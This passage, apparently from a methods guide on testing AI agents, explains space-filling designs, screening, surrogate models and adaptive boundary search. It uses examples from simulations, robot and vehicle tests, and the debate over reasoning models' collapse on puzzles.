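With an eleventh as many runs as the grid, this design shows that stealth alone is not enough, since the slowest team has the most stealth. It locates the minimum stealth a fast team needs much less precisely. Only one fast team has very little stealth (speed 10, stealth 1), and the next lowest stealth among the fast teams is 6. If the first team fails and the second succeeds, the minimum could be anywhere from 2 to 6.

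### Building a Latin hypercube

To build a Latin hypercube with n points, the experimenter chooses n equally spaced levels across each factor's range and lists each factor's levels in a separate column, in its own random order. Each row is a design point. Adding a factor adds a column but no points, whereas adding a factor with 11 levels to a full grid multiplies the number of points by 11. An 11-point Latin hypercube that varies speed and stealth still tests 11 different speeds if stealth turns out not to matter.

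In the worst case, random orders make speed and stealth rise together, and their effects are completely aliased. The correlation between two random columns has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.32 for 11 points, so it was lucky that the correlation in the design above was only −0.08. Woods and Lewis describe one remedy, the maximin design, which makes the two closest points as far apart as possible.

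A design can also keep the correlations between factors small. Thomas Cioppa and Thomas Lucas constructed nearly orthogonal Latin hypercubes, in which every correlation between factors is below 0.03. One of these designs handles up to 29 factors with 257 points. In a random Latin hypercube of that size, a typical correlation would be about 0.06, and the largest among the 406 pairs of factors would probably be near 0.2. Exactly orthogonal designs exist, but Nguyen and Lin point out in *A Note on Near-Orthogonal Latin Hypercubes with Good Space-Filling Properties* that they come in few sizes and may leave large gaps. At one second per point, the 257-point design takes less than five minutes, while running every combination of high and low settings for 29 factors would take 17 years.

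Latin hypercubes are awkward for factors with only two settings, such as missing information (B) and error messages (E) in the repair task. Woods and Lewis describe sliced designs, in which several smaller Latin hypercubes (slices) together form a large one. The experimenter could use one slice for each of the four combinations of B and E.

A more serious weakness for testing agents is that these designs almost never include the hardest corner, where every factor is at its most difficult setting. A random 65-point Latin hypercube with five factors has about one chance in 18 million of containing it, and only about two of the 65 points have all five factors in the harder half of their ranges. Two points are too few to establish that an agent fails only when several conditions are severe at once. Adding the 16 corners of the half fraction with E = ABCD, which include the hardest one, solves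 this with relatively few extra points.

### Delivering food with 40 factors

Kleijnen and colleagues illustrate their advice with a MANA simulation first studied by Wolf. In the simulation, a military convoy delivers food to civilians in a city while a lone attacker harasses it. They wanted to know whether the convoy could act in a way that fed many people under most conditions. Of the 40 factors, 15 described the convoy and its escort, 14 the civilians and 11 the attacker.

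The first experiment combined 16 random Latin hypercubes of 40 points each. With 50 repeats at each of the 640 points, it took 32,000 runs, which a computing cluster finished in 7.5 hours. The convoy's own factors had very little effect. Communication distance, the maximum distance at which civilians could notice the convoy or hear about it from each other, mattered more. This factor interacted with the age of the information. A longer distance always meant that more people ate when civilians passed on only current information, but it helped only up to a point when they also passed on old information.

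The second experiment concentrated on four factors that the convoy might influence: its speed, its escort's speed and two communication distances. A 17-point Latin hypercube covered these factors, and a 33-point one covered the conditions outside the convoy's control. The 33-point design was kept small by treating 27 factors that had seemed unimportant as a single factor, so they were all raised and lowered together. Pairing every point of one design with every point of the other gave 561 combinations, again with 50 repeats each.

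Kleijnen and colleagues gave each of the 17 policies a loss that increased with the number of the 70 civilians left unfed and with the variation between runs. The best policy combined long communication distances with moderately low speeds. It fed 57 people on average and had a loss of 375, while 13 of the other 16 policies had losses between 540 and 1,170. The advice to travel slowly and broadcast the convoy's position is plausible, but it depends on the analysts' decision to treat communication distance, originally a property of the civilians, as something the convoy could control by announcing itself. The simulation cannot show whether a real announcement would increase that distance.

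Crossing two designs in this way would also suit an operator who can choose an agent's settings, such as its retry rule, but not the conditions it will meet.

### Sequential bifurcation

When there are hundreds of factors and probably only a few matter, sequential bifurcation finds those few by repeatedly splitting groups of factors in half. Suppose eight conditions might harm the repair agent, but only the sixth does, lowering its success rate from 90% to 60%. Without random error, the search would go as follows.

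| Conditions at their hard level | Success rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | |
| all eight | 60% | at least one condition matters |
| 1 to 4 | 90% | 1 to 4 are harmless, so the loss comes from 5 to 8 |
| 1 to 6 | 60% | the loss comes from 5 or 6 |
| 1 to 5 | 90% | the loss comes from 6 |

This takes five design points, compared with nine for changing one condition at a time. If only one of 128 conditions had an effect, it would take nine design points instead of 129. In an ecological simulation with 281 factors, the method identified 15 important ones from 77 design points, including some that the ecologists had not expected. In 2006 Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson applied it to a simulated supply chain for an Ericsson factory and reduced 92 factors to 11 using 21 design points with five repeats each.

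Shi, Kleijnen and Liu list the conditions under which the screening method works best in *Factor screening for simulation with multiple responses*. A second-order equation should describe the simulation adequately, the experimenter should know the direction of every main effect, and factors without important main effects should not interact. In experiments on agents, knowing the directions is usually the easiest condition to meet.

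The limited range of a success rate causes more trouble, because the rate cannot fall below zero. If the agent never succeeds when conditions 1 to 4 are hard, it will not succeed when all eight are hard either. The difference is zero, so the method would discard conditions 5 to 8 as harmless even if they were severe. One safeguard is to also run each combination with the hard and easy settings swapped, which would test conditions 5 to 8 alone but doubles the number of combinations. Another is to make the hard settings mild enough that the agent sometimes succeeds even when all eight conditions are hard.

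Random error also removes most of the savings from sequential bifurcation. Detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in pass rate between two combinations takes about 100 runs of each, so a search with 21 combinations would need about 2,100 runs. A Plackett-Burman design with 96 combinations, each run twice, could estimate all 92 main effects about as precisely with 192 runs if interactions are small. *Factor Screening in Simulation Experiments*, a review of sequential bifurcation, mentions a version for pass-or-fail outputs, but the method is mainly useful when each new combination takes a lot of work to set up and is easy to repeat.

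### Surrogate models

A surrogate model, such as the response surfaces in the previous section, is a fitted approximation that predicts a simulation's output at points nobody has run. Sanchez and colleagues tried several other kinds on a harder version of capture the flag, whose surface had flat areas, smooth slopes and abrupt transitions. They fitted each to the same 65-point nearly orthogonal Latin hypercube.

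The second-order equation blurred the abrupt transitions. A regression tree repeatedly splits the data in two at whichever value of a factor best separates high outcomes from low ones. It represents a sudden change well, but has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a series of small steps. A combination of regression and tree came closer to the true surface. So did a Gaussian process, though it was less accurate near some edges.

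A Gaussian process predicts the outcome at a new point from the results at nearby points, giving more weight to closer ones. In a common version, the correlation between outcomes at two points a distance d apart is e^(−θd²), where θ is estimated from the data. Suppose θ = 1, the average success rate is 50%, and the only result so far is a precisely measured 90% at one point. Half a coded unit away, the correlation is 0.78, so the prediction is 50 + 0.78 × 40, or 81%. Two units away, the correlation is 0.02 and the prediction falls to 51%. Each factor can have its own θ, and a value near zero means the factor has little effect on the outcome.

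In a simulation with random results, the observed 90% is uncertain. Haas (2020), in *Experimental Design for Simulation*, describes the usual solution, which is to add a noise term called the nugget. If the noise variance is a quarter of the variance of the surface, the weight falls from 0.78 to 0.62 and the first prediction falls from 81% to 75%. For pass-or-fail data, analysts usually model the log-odds instead. A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for every prediction, which helps analysts choose where to run the simulation next.

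A flexible surrogate can closely match the data it was fitted to and still predict badly, so it should be tested on new points. Kleijnen and colleagues suggest running the simulation at a few more points, perhaps from a small Latin hypercube, and comparing the results with the predictions. They also recommend asking experts whether the directions of the estimated effects make sense. For an agent, ten new points with 20 runs each would be a reasonable test, but an error of 10 percentage points at any one of them means little, because a success rate near 50% estimated from 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Some of the new points should lie near the predicted boundary, since a surrogate can score well overall just because most points are obvious passes or failures.

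### Where a simulated ecosystem tips

In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) used these methods to find a tipping point in a simulation of foxes hunting bandicoots, small Australian marsupials. The bandicoots eat grass, and people hunt both species in certain zones. The 13 factors included the share of grassland open to hunting, the hunting quotas and the energy each animal gains from food. Saves and colleagues scored each run 0 if both species went extinct, 0.5 if only the bandicoots survived, and 1 if both species survived.

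The study started with a 650-point Latin hypercube and five random seeds per point, for 3,250 runs in all. Both species died out in 60% of runs and both survived in only 13%. A linear analysis explained 43% of the variation in the score, with the share of hunting zones accounting for about 26%. A regression tree placed the main tipping point at hunting zones covering about 31% of the grassland. Above 31%, the average score was only 0.08 if the hunting quota for bandicoots was over 18%. Below 31%, the outcome depended more on feeding, and the average score was 0.07 if bandicoots gained fewer than 4 units of energy from a meal.

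A tree would produce a split even if the decline were gradual, so the split alone does not prove that the system tips. A straight-line decline across the tested range of 0 to 100% would put the split near 50%, so a split at 31% suggests that most of the change occurs in the lower part of the range. It does not show how abrupt the change is. Testing closely spaced values around 31%, with the other factors fixed, would show this. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* reports a clearer case from 2013, in which unemployment in a simulated economy stayed low until a certain point and then rose sharply as the economy collapsed.

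Saves and colleagues next restricted three factors to the ranges where survival was possible and ran a new 650-point design with 20 repeats per point. They chose 20 because it was the average number needed to estimate the score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Twenty repeats are too few near a tipping point, where outcomes vary most. A point where half the runs end in extinction and half in coexistence needs 96 repeats for the same precision, and so does a condition where an agent succeeds half the time.

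They trained a neural network on these 13,000 runs and tested it on withheld design points, keeping all repeats of a point together, which prevented the network from scoring well by memorizing points it had already seen. It predicted 80.1% of outcomes correctly, while always guessing coexistence would have been right 58% of the time. They estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 89.6%, because runs at the same point can end differently. That ceiling is slightly too high because they compared each run with the most common result of a group that included it. For a point where two outcomes are equally likely, this method gives a ceiling of about 59% with 20 repeats and 69% with five, when the true ceiling is 50%.

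Interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in the surrogate's predicted chance of coexistence, which suggests why the linear analysis had done badly. More hunting zones helped both species survive when bandicoots gained a lot of energy from food, probably because hunting also killed foxes, but did harm when bandicoots gained little. Within the narrower ranges, Saves and colleagues found another tipping point at hunting zones of about 15%. This does not contradict the earlier 31%, because it concerns the chance of coexistence rather than the average score, and the quotas and feeding levels were different.

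*Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, 2026) adapts this procedure to a farming simulation in which some factors exist only when others have certain values. Agent environments often have such factors too. For example, the delay before a retry is a factor only if the harness allows retries.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Suppose one run of the repair agent takes 20 minutes and costs $1. The 32,000 runs of the first convoy experiment would then cost $32,000 and take 444 days if done one at a time. Running 100 copies in parallel would cut the time to about four and a half days at the same cost. A 65-point Latin hypercube with ten runs per point would cost $650 and take about two hours, also with 100 copies.

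Cost also limits simulations that use language models to represent people. In *Eco3S* (2026), a system for simulating societies, the number of model calls increases with population size and with each person's chance of responding. Its developers chose the settings partly to limit cost, after "non-exhaustive pilot tests", so it remains unclear how much the results depend on those settings.

Fine grids and 50 repeats at hundreds of points are therefore impractical for most agent experiments. Space-filling designs are still feasible, and they often work better when the runs are spread over more points. If a program generates the environments, 650 points with one run each cover the range far better than 65 points with ten, and a surrogate model can pool the results of neighboring points. Repeating runs at a few points still helps to distinguish random variation from a poor surrogate fit.

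The order of runs matters more when each run is slow. Kleijnen and colleagues give the example of comparing two systems with 30 day-long runs of each. Finishing the first system before starting the second would give no comparison until day 31, while alternating between them gives a rough one on day 2. An agent experiment that might run out of money should likewise start with a small design that is useful by itself, then add points in stages.

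Simulation analysts' practice of testing the whole range is also feasible if a fast program takes the agent's place. A reference solver that takes a second per run could check thousands of settings of the repair environment overnight, before any paid runs with the language model. The solver cannot locate the settings where the language model starts to fail, because the two fail for different reasons.

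Simulation loses one of its advantages when the agent runs on a provider's servers, because the provider may change the model between stages. The experiment is then partly a field trial, so each new stage should repeat some of the earlier points, as with a fold-over.

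## Placing further runs near the boundary

A coarse first design shows roughly where an agent starts to fail, and the experimenter can then concentrate the remaining runs there, because runs far from the boundary give little information about its position. In the earlier example of twelve-step repairs with one automatic retry, the agent's success rate falls to 50% when about 22% of calls fail. Suppose a second agent has the same success curve shifted five points to the right, so that its threshold is 27%. Both agents pass about 90% of runs when no calls fail and almost none when 60% fail, so even a thousand runs at those two failure rates would hardly tell them apart. When 25% of calls fail, the first agent passes 41% of runs and the second 55%, and about 200 runs of each would probably reveal the difference.

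### Bisection and staircases

With one factor and no randomness, the experimenter can use bisection. They test the midpoint of the range, keep the half that must contain the threshold, and repeat. Six runs narrow a range of 0 to 60% to less than one percentage point, which would otherwise take about 60 evenly spaced runs.

Random results break this method. The example's first run is at the 30% level, which is above the threshold, but the agent still passes 29% of runs there. After a lucky pass, the experimenter discards everything below 30%, including the true threshold, and no later run can correct the mistake. Repeating the runs at each midpoint helps at first, but as the search nears the threshold, the success rate gets closer to 50% and each decision takes more runs. It takes about 600 runs to tell a success rate of 45% from one of 50%.

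A staircase, or up-and-down design, works better because it never rules out part of the range. The experimenter makes the task one step harder after each pass and one step easier after each failure. Several research groups developed the method independently in the 1940s, and early users applied it to testing explosives and measuring the limits of human senses. If the failure rate starts at 10% and moves in steps of 5 points, the repair agent might pass at 10% and 15%, fail at 20%, pass at 15% and 20%, and fail at 25%. A lucky pass wastes only a run or two, since the next level is harder and the agent will probably fail there.

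This staircase settles around the 50% threshold. To target a higher success rate, the experimenter can make the task harder only after k passes in a row at the same level, and easier after any failure. The two moves are equally likely when the chance of k passes in a row is one half, or pᵏ = 0.5, where p is the success rate at that level. That gives a success rate of 71% for two passes, 79% for three and 89% for six.

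The traditional estimate of the threshold is an average of the levels visited, but the starting point and the step size can bias it. Fitting a curve to all the runs is usually better. A bigger drawback of the staircase for agents is that each run has to finish before the next begins, so 40 runs of 20 minutes take over 13 hours. The experimenter can instead run five attempts at once and choose the next level from the majority result. Each attempt should use a fault drawn at random, or a series of easy faults will push the staircase to levels that are too hard.

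*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to test questions for language models. After a few questions of varied difficulty, its method picks each new question to be as informative as possible at the current estimate of the model's ability, which means the model has about an even chance of passing it. If the model's ability is outside the range that the existing questions cover, the method searches for new questions. Similarly, an experimenter who finds no threshold within the tested range has to extend it.

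### The straddle rule

With several factors, no pair of runs can bracket the whole boundary. The experimenter could run a separate staircase for failing calls at every combination of the other factors, but with three levels for each of four other factors that would take 81 staircases. The usual procedure is more economical:

1. Run a coarse design that covers the whole range, such as a Latin hypercube with some corners added.
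2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome at any point, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. Make new runs where the predicted outcome is close to the target and still uncertain.
4. Refit the model and repeat, until a stopping rule is met or the budget runs out.

The third step needs a rule for weighing closeness against uncertainty. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues proposed one in 2005, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, and called it the straddle. The score of a candidate point x is

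1.96 × s(x) − |m(x) − t|,

where m(x) is the predicted value, s(x) its standard deviation and t the target. The next run goes to the candidate with the highest score. The table applies the rule to the repair agent on the log-odds scale, where a 50% success rate means t = 0. The predictions come from the boundary equation fitted earlier, and the uncertainties are invented. They are smallest where the experimenter has already made many runs.

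| Candidate | m(x) | Predicted success | s(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps, 15% of calls fail | 0.0 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 11 steps, 7.5% fail | −0.1 | 48% | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| 12 steps, none fail | 1.0 | 73% | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 4 steps, none fail | 3.0 | 95% | 0.7 | −1.63 |

The eight-step repair is exactly on the predicted boundary, but the experimenter already knows its success rate well. The eleven-step repair scores highest because it is nearly as close and much less certain. If the agent then passes five of ten runs on it, the prediction hardly changes, but its uncertainty falls to about 0.44 and the repair's score drops to about 0.75. If the other scores stay the same, the next runs go to the twelve-step repair with perfect tools.

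A negative score means the 95% interval around the prediction does not include the target. For the four-step repair, the interval for the log-odds runs from 1.6 to 4.4, so the agent almost certainly passes more than half of these repairs. This prediction is more uncertain than the one for eleven steps, but reducing that uncertainty would not help locate the boundary.

Bryan and colleagues compared several rules on a wavy function of two factors. The straddle needed 106 runs to put 99% of test points on the correct side of the target. Always choosing the most uncertain point took 207 runs, and choosing at random took 617. A rule based only on how doubtful each point's side was never reached 99%, because it found one stretch of boundary and kept choosing points there. On a function with sudden jumps, the straddle needed 963 runs and a closely related rule needed only 740, so the straddle is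 good but not always the best. These functions gave a numerical value for each run, so similar accuracy with pass-or-fail results would take more runs.

*Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) applies the same rule to learn the conditions under which a robot's skill works.

Changing the multiplier from 1.96 can change where the runs are placed. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024) tried two other values on a function with two separate peaks above the target. With a multiplier of 1, all the runs went to points already predicted to be near the target. With 10, the runs were almost evenly spaced rather than concentrated near the target. They therefore draw a new multiplier at random before each run, with an average of about 1.25, so that the search alternates irregularly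 between refining the estimated boundary and exploring elsewhere.

The straddle also tends to choose points at the edges of the range, where the model is less certain because it has data on only one side. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem with pass-or-fail outcomes. It recommends rules that calculate how a pass or a failure at each candidate point would change the classification of the whole range. These rules choose points further inside the range and gave more reliable results in the paper's tests. Some runs at the edges are still worthwhile when testing an agent, because the hardest combination of conditions can be there.

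A different rule multiplies the uncertainty by the steepness of the fitted surface. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation*, use it to test groups of drones, after a first stage that only explores. The rule needs no target, so it is useful when nobody has defined success. But it is poorly suited to finding the 90% boundary, because success typically falls fastest near 50%.

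Agent runs are slow and easy to parallelize, so the experimenter will usually want a batch of new points, but the 50 highest-scoring points may be nearly identical. One remedy is to pick the best point, reduce the uncertainty around it as if the run had already happened, and then pick the next. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) instead generate many points along the current estimate of the boundary and run a well-spaced subset. This often took fewer runs than other methods, although they tested it only on simulations without random error.

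### Deciding when to stop

Gotovos and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, derived a stopping rule with an accuracy guarantee. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the outcome at every candidate point. It classifies a point as above the target once the whole interval is above the target minus a tolerance chosen in advance, and as below the target once the whole interval is below the target plus that tolerance. Each new run goes to the unclassified point whose side is most in doubt, and the search ends when every point is classified. With a target of 50% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, every point classified as above the target has a true success rate of at least 45%, at the overall confidence level the experimenter chose.

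The straddle is nearly a special case of this algorithm, with intervals of 1.96 standard deviations, but the guarantee requires much wider intervals. For 1,000 candidate points and 95% confidence, the formula gives 4.6 standard deviations at the first run and 6.3 at the hundredth. Inatsu and colleagues consider such values too conservative in practice. The guarantee also assumes that the true surface is a typical draw from the Gaussian process the experimenter specified, and that errors are normal. An agent whose success rate jumps between nearby conditions would violate the first assumption, and single pass-or-fail runs violate the second.

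For an operator, a good rule is to stop adding runs once the boundary is known precisely enough for the decision it has to support. The experimenter might stop when the 95% interval for the threshold is narrower than two steps at each of three failure rates, and then check the result with fresh runs on both sides of the boundary. Stopping when the boundary no longer moves between rounds is simpler but can mislead, because the boundary also stays still when all the new runs are in a part of it that is already well known.

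Whatever the stopping rule, the overall pass rate is an even worse measure of reliability here than in a factorial design. A search that concentrates runs near the 50% boundary will produce a pass rate near 50% even for an excellent agent.

### An automated vehicle approaching a traffic jam

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, carried out the first two steps of this procedure for a simulated car. The car approaches the end of a traffic jam on a bend, detects the last vehicle by radar and brakes. A run succeeded if the car avoided a collision. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the vehicle ahead from 5 to 20 km/h, and the width of the radar's field of view from 10 to 25 degrees. The radar is part of the car, not its surroundings, so the boundary depends partly on the agent's design.

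Batsch and colleagues made four sets of runs, with 100 or 1,000 points placed either at random or by a Latin hypercube. They fitted a Gaussian process classifier to 90% of each set and tested it on the rest. The classifier predicts the probability of a collision at any point. With 100 random points it classified all ten test cases correctly, and with 100 Latin hypercube points it got one wrong, a case right on the boundary. Ten test cases are far too few to show whether one way of placing points is better than the other.

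The distance between boundaries is more informative. Going from 100 to 1,000 points moved the estimated boundary by at most 3.75 units with the Latin hypercube and 4.75 with random points. The two methods' boundaries were up to 4.5 units apart with 100 points and up to 1.25 with 1,000. A slight advantage for the Latin hypercube with few points is plausible but weakly supported, because the comparison uses one set of points per method and only the largest shift in each boundary. The distance also mixes km/h with degrees, so expressing speed in other units would change it.

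The classifier was least certain near the limits of the tested ranges. Batsch and colleagues left the focused runs for future work, but their results show where they would go. A car with a radar width of 11.4 degrees, travelling at 47.3 km/h, collided with a vehicle ahead travelling at 15.8 km/h. At almost the same speeds, a car with a radar width of 13.3 degrees did not collide. The classifier estimated the boundary at about 12.3 degrees, so one run there would roughly halve the gap between the two known results.

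### ROBOGATE's boundary for friction and mass

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports two stages of simulated tests of industrial robots at the South Korean company AgentAI. The robots followed a fixed program for picking up an object and putting it down. The first stage used a Latin hypercube design with 20,000 runs, half with a Franka arm, which has a two-fingered gripper, and half with a UR5e arm, which uses suction. The second, focused stage added 10,000 Franka runs in a narrower region. Eight factors varied for the Franka, including friction, mass, size and the number of obstacles.

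Kim fitted a logistic regression with an interaction to the 20,000 Franka runs from both stages. Setting the success rate to 50% gives the friction needed to handle an object of mass m, in kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula gives a friction of 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg, as the paper states. For 1 kg the paper states 0.62, but the formula gives 1.888/2.291, or 0.82. At 1 kg and a friction of 0.62, the fitted equation predicts that the robot succeeds only 39% of the time.

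The required friction rises steeply for heavier objects. It reaches 1.2, the highest value tested, at about 1.4 kg, and would be 2.6 at 2 kg, the heaviest object tested. The equation therefore predicts that for objects heavier than about 1.4 kg, fewer than half the runs will succeed at any friction tested.

Kim also recommends separate limits for factory use, including friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. Kim's equation predicts a success rate of about 33% for an object just inside both limits. When two factors interact, setting a separate limit on each can still allow conditions on the failure side of the boundary.

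The evidence that the second stage helped is also weak. Kim measured how often a risk model ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. This figure rose from 0.754 with the first stage alone to 0.780 with both. But the second model had twice as many Franka runs, so some of the small gain may come from the extra data rather than from the placement of the runs. Kim describes a comparison with 20,000 evenly spread runs, but gives the same 0.754 for them as for the first stage alone. The measure also does not directly test how accurately the model locates the boundary.

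The way Kim chose the region is one likely reason for the small gain. For each numerical factor, the method divides the range into ten bins, averages success in each bin over all the other factors, and keeps the range covered by bins that average between 30 and 70%. This averaging can hide where the boundary is. Suppose the repair agent always succeeds with few irrelevant files and always fails with many, whatever the length of the repair. Every length then averages 50%, and the method treats the whole range of lengths as part of the boundary. The method can also drop a bin that averages 20% even though the boundary runs through it. For the Franka, all the mass bins above 0.94 kg in Kim's list of danger zones averaged between 7 and 21%. If these are first-stage figures, the rule would exclude heavy objects, including some that the robot might handle at high friction.

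The robot succeeded in 63.9% of second-stage runs, compared with 33.3% of first-stage runs. Contrary to Kim's interpretation, this doesn't confirm that the method found the transition zone, because a region where the robot always succeeds at 64% of points and always fails at the others would give the same average. Kim puts the second stage's coverage of the true 30 to 70% zone at 31.1%, below the roughly 40% expected from even sampling within the narrowed ranges. Scoring individual points with a fitted model, as the straddle does, would avoid the problem because it accounts for combinations of factors.

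Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models on 68 scenarios, and none succeeded at any of them. A boundary search is no use in such a case until the experimenter finds conditions easy enough for some runs to pass.

### Reserving runs for exploration

Focused sampling can locate one boundary precisely while missing another. The repair agent might fail on long repairs with unreliable tools, and also on short repairs with one unusual combination of missing information and irrelevant files. The first design reveals the first region. If no early run falls in the second, the model predicts success there with growing confidence, and the straddle selects no runs there.

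In *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021) compared four kinds of surrogate model on four simulated driving tasks with 5 to 20 factors. They either spread the runs evenly or concentrated them where the outcome was uncertain. The worst surrogate with concentrated runs often predicted dangerous cases better than the best one with evenly spread runs. Most surrogates could identify 90% of the dangerous cases very efficiently, but for the last 10% they were sometimes no better than picking cases at random.

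The remedy is to reserve some runs for points chosen without regard to the model's predictions. Suppose an unexpected failing region takes up 5% of the tested range. A first design of 20 random points has a 36% chance of missing it. With 60 more exploratory points, the chance that all 80 miss falls below 2%. In an experiment with 400 runs, the experimenter could spread the first 100 evenly, then do six rounds of 50, each with 40 runs near the boundary and 10 elsewhere. Every combination of the two-setting factors should get some of the exploratory runs.

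An exploratory run that lands in a failing region helps only if the experimenter can tell its failure from a chance one. Where the agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, 60 exploratory runs will produce about six failures by chance. The experimenter can repeat each failed point three times, which takes about 18 more runs. All three repeats at a point would fail by chance only once in a thousand, so three more failures are good evidence of a second boundary, and the focused runs can begin there too.

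Because exploratory runs are placed independently of the model, they also provide a fair test of its predictions across the whole range. They help to detect a change in the agent during the experiment, which could otherwise look like a shift in the boundary because a focused search puts most of its later runs in one place. But a modest number of exploratory runs cannot reliably find a very small failing region. If the region covers 1% of the range, 60 runs will miss it more often than not, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

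## When agent performance is not smooth

Fractional designs, response surfaces and most surrogate models assume that similar conditions give similar results, and that most of the variation comes from one or two factors at a time. Agents can violate both assumptions. Some failures occur only when several conditions are bad at once, and some declines are so abrupt that a fitted curve puts the boundary in the wrong place. But many reported jumps may be smooth declines, or may come from how the experimenters set and scored the task.

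### Failures that need three conditions at once

Suppose the repair agent succeeds 90% of the time at every combination of length (A), missing information (B) and failing calls (C) except the hardest, where it succeeds 10% of the time. In the full eight-point design, each of the seven effects is a signed sum of the success rates divided by four. Equal rates cancel in each sum, so only the 80-point shortfall at the hardest combination contributes. That combination has a plus sign in all seven sums, so every effect is −80/4 = −20 points. The three-factor interaction is therefore as large as each main effect, although fractional designs rely on it being small.

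A half fraction has only four of the eight points, and its results depend entirely on which four.

| Half fraction | Points (A, B, C) | Success rates | Estimate for each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = AB | − − +, + − −, − + −, + + + | 90, 90, 90, 10% | −40 points |
| C = −AB | − − −, + + −, + − +, − + + | 90% at all four | 0 |

In the first half, each estimate is the sum of a main effect and its aliased interaction, −20 − 20 = −40. A reader would conclude that each factor does a lot of harm by itself, when none does any harm unless the other two are also present. The second half does not include the failing corner, so repeating its runs would never reveal the problem.

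Adding factors dilutes the effects further. If the agent fails only when all five conditions are hard, the full 32-point design gives 31 effects of −5 percentage points each. With five runs at each design point, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, so none of the 31 effects would stand out. The failing point is still easy to spot in the raw results. If the agent's success rate there is 10%, it passes at most one of the five runs about 92% of the time, while the chance that any of the other 31 points does that badly is about 1.4%. The pass rate at every design point is therefore worth checking before any effects are calculated.

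### How steep a smooth decline can be

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps, but its accuracy per step is the same there as at any other length. The decline looks far more abrupt when plotted against a factor that increases the number of steps exponentially.

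The Tower of Hanoi is such a task. The solver moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution at two constant levels of reliability.

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable per move |
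|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% |

At 99% reliability, adding three disks lowers success from 73% to 8%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for a collapse. Making errors ten times rarer raises the threshold by only three or four disks.

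In other puzzles, the number of moves grows at other rates. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) lists the shortest solutions for four puzzles. In Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, the number of moves grows in proportion to the number of blocks. In Checkers Jumping, where N red and N blue pieces swap places along a line, the shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. River Crossing has no formula in N alone, because the number of moves also depends on how many people the boat holds. An experimenter who suspects a jump should therefore replot success against the number of moves before drawing a conclusion.

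### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim of a sudden collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used these four puzzles. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and compared some of them with standard versions of the same models. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero, at around seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a fundamental limit.

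*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the experiment was at fault. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the experiment counted every attempt at these cases as a failure. A reference solver would have exposed these unsolvable design points.

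Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before this limit, and suggested that the models were shortening their answers rather than running out of tokens. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

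In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, and the main results held. Most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of about 1,000 with ten. Output limits are a poor explanation for these failures, because a model that stops early to save space leaves an incomplete list rather than an illegal move near the beginning.

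Lawsen's third argument was that several models could solve a 15-disk tower, which takes 32,767 moves, if asked for a short program that prints the solution. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran few trials. This shows that the models knew the algorithm but not that they could carry it out move by move, and Shojaee and colleagues had found that knowing the algorithm was not enough to do that. The result also shows that the threshold depends on the form of the answer. It is about eight disks for a list of moves and more than 15 for a program. The second figure is the relevant one for an operator whose agent can run code.

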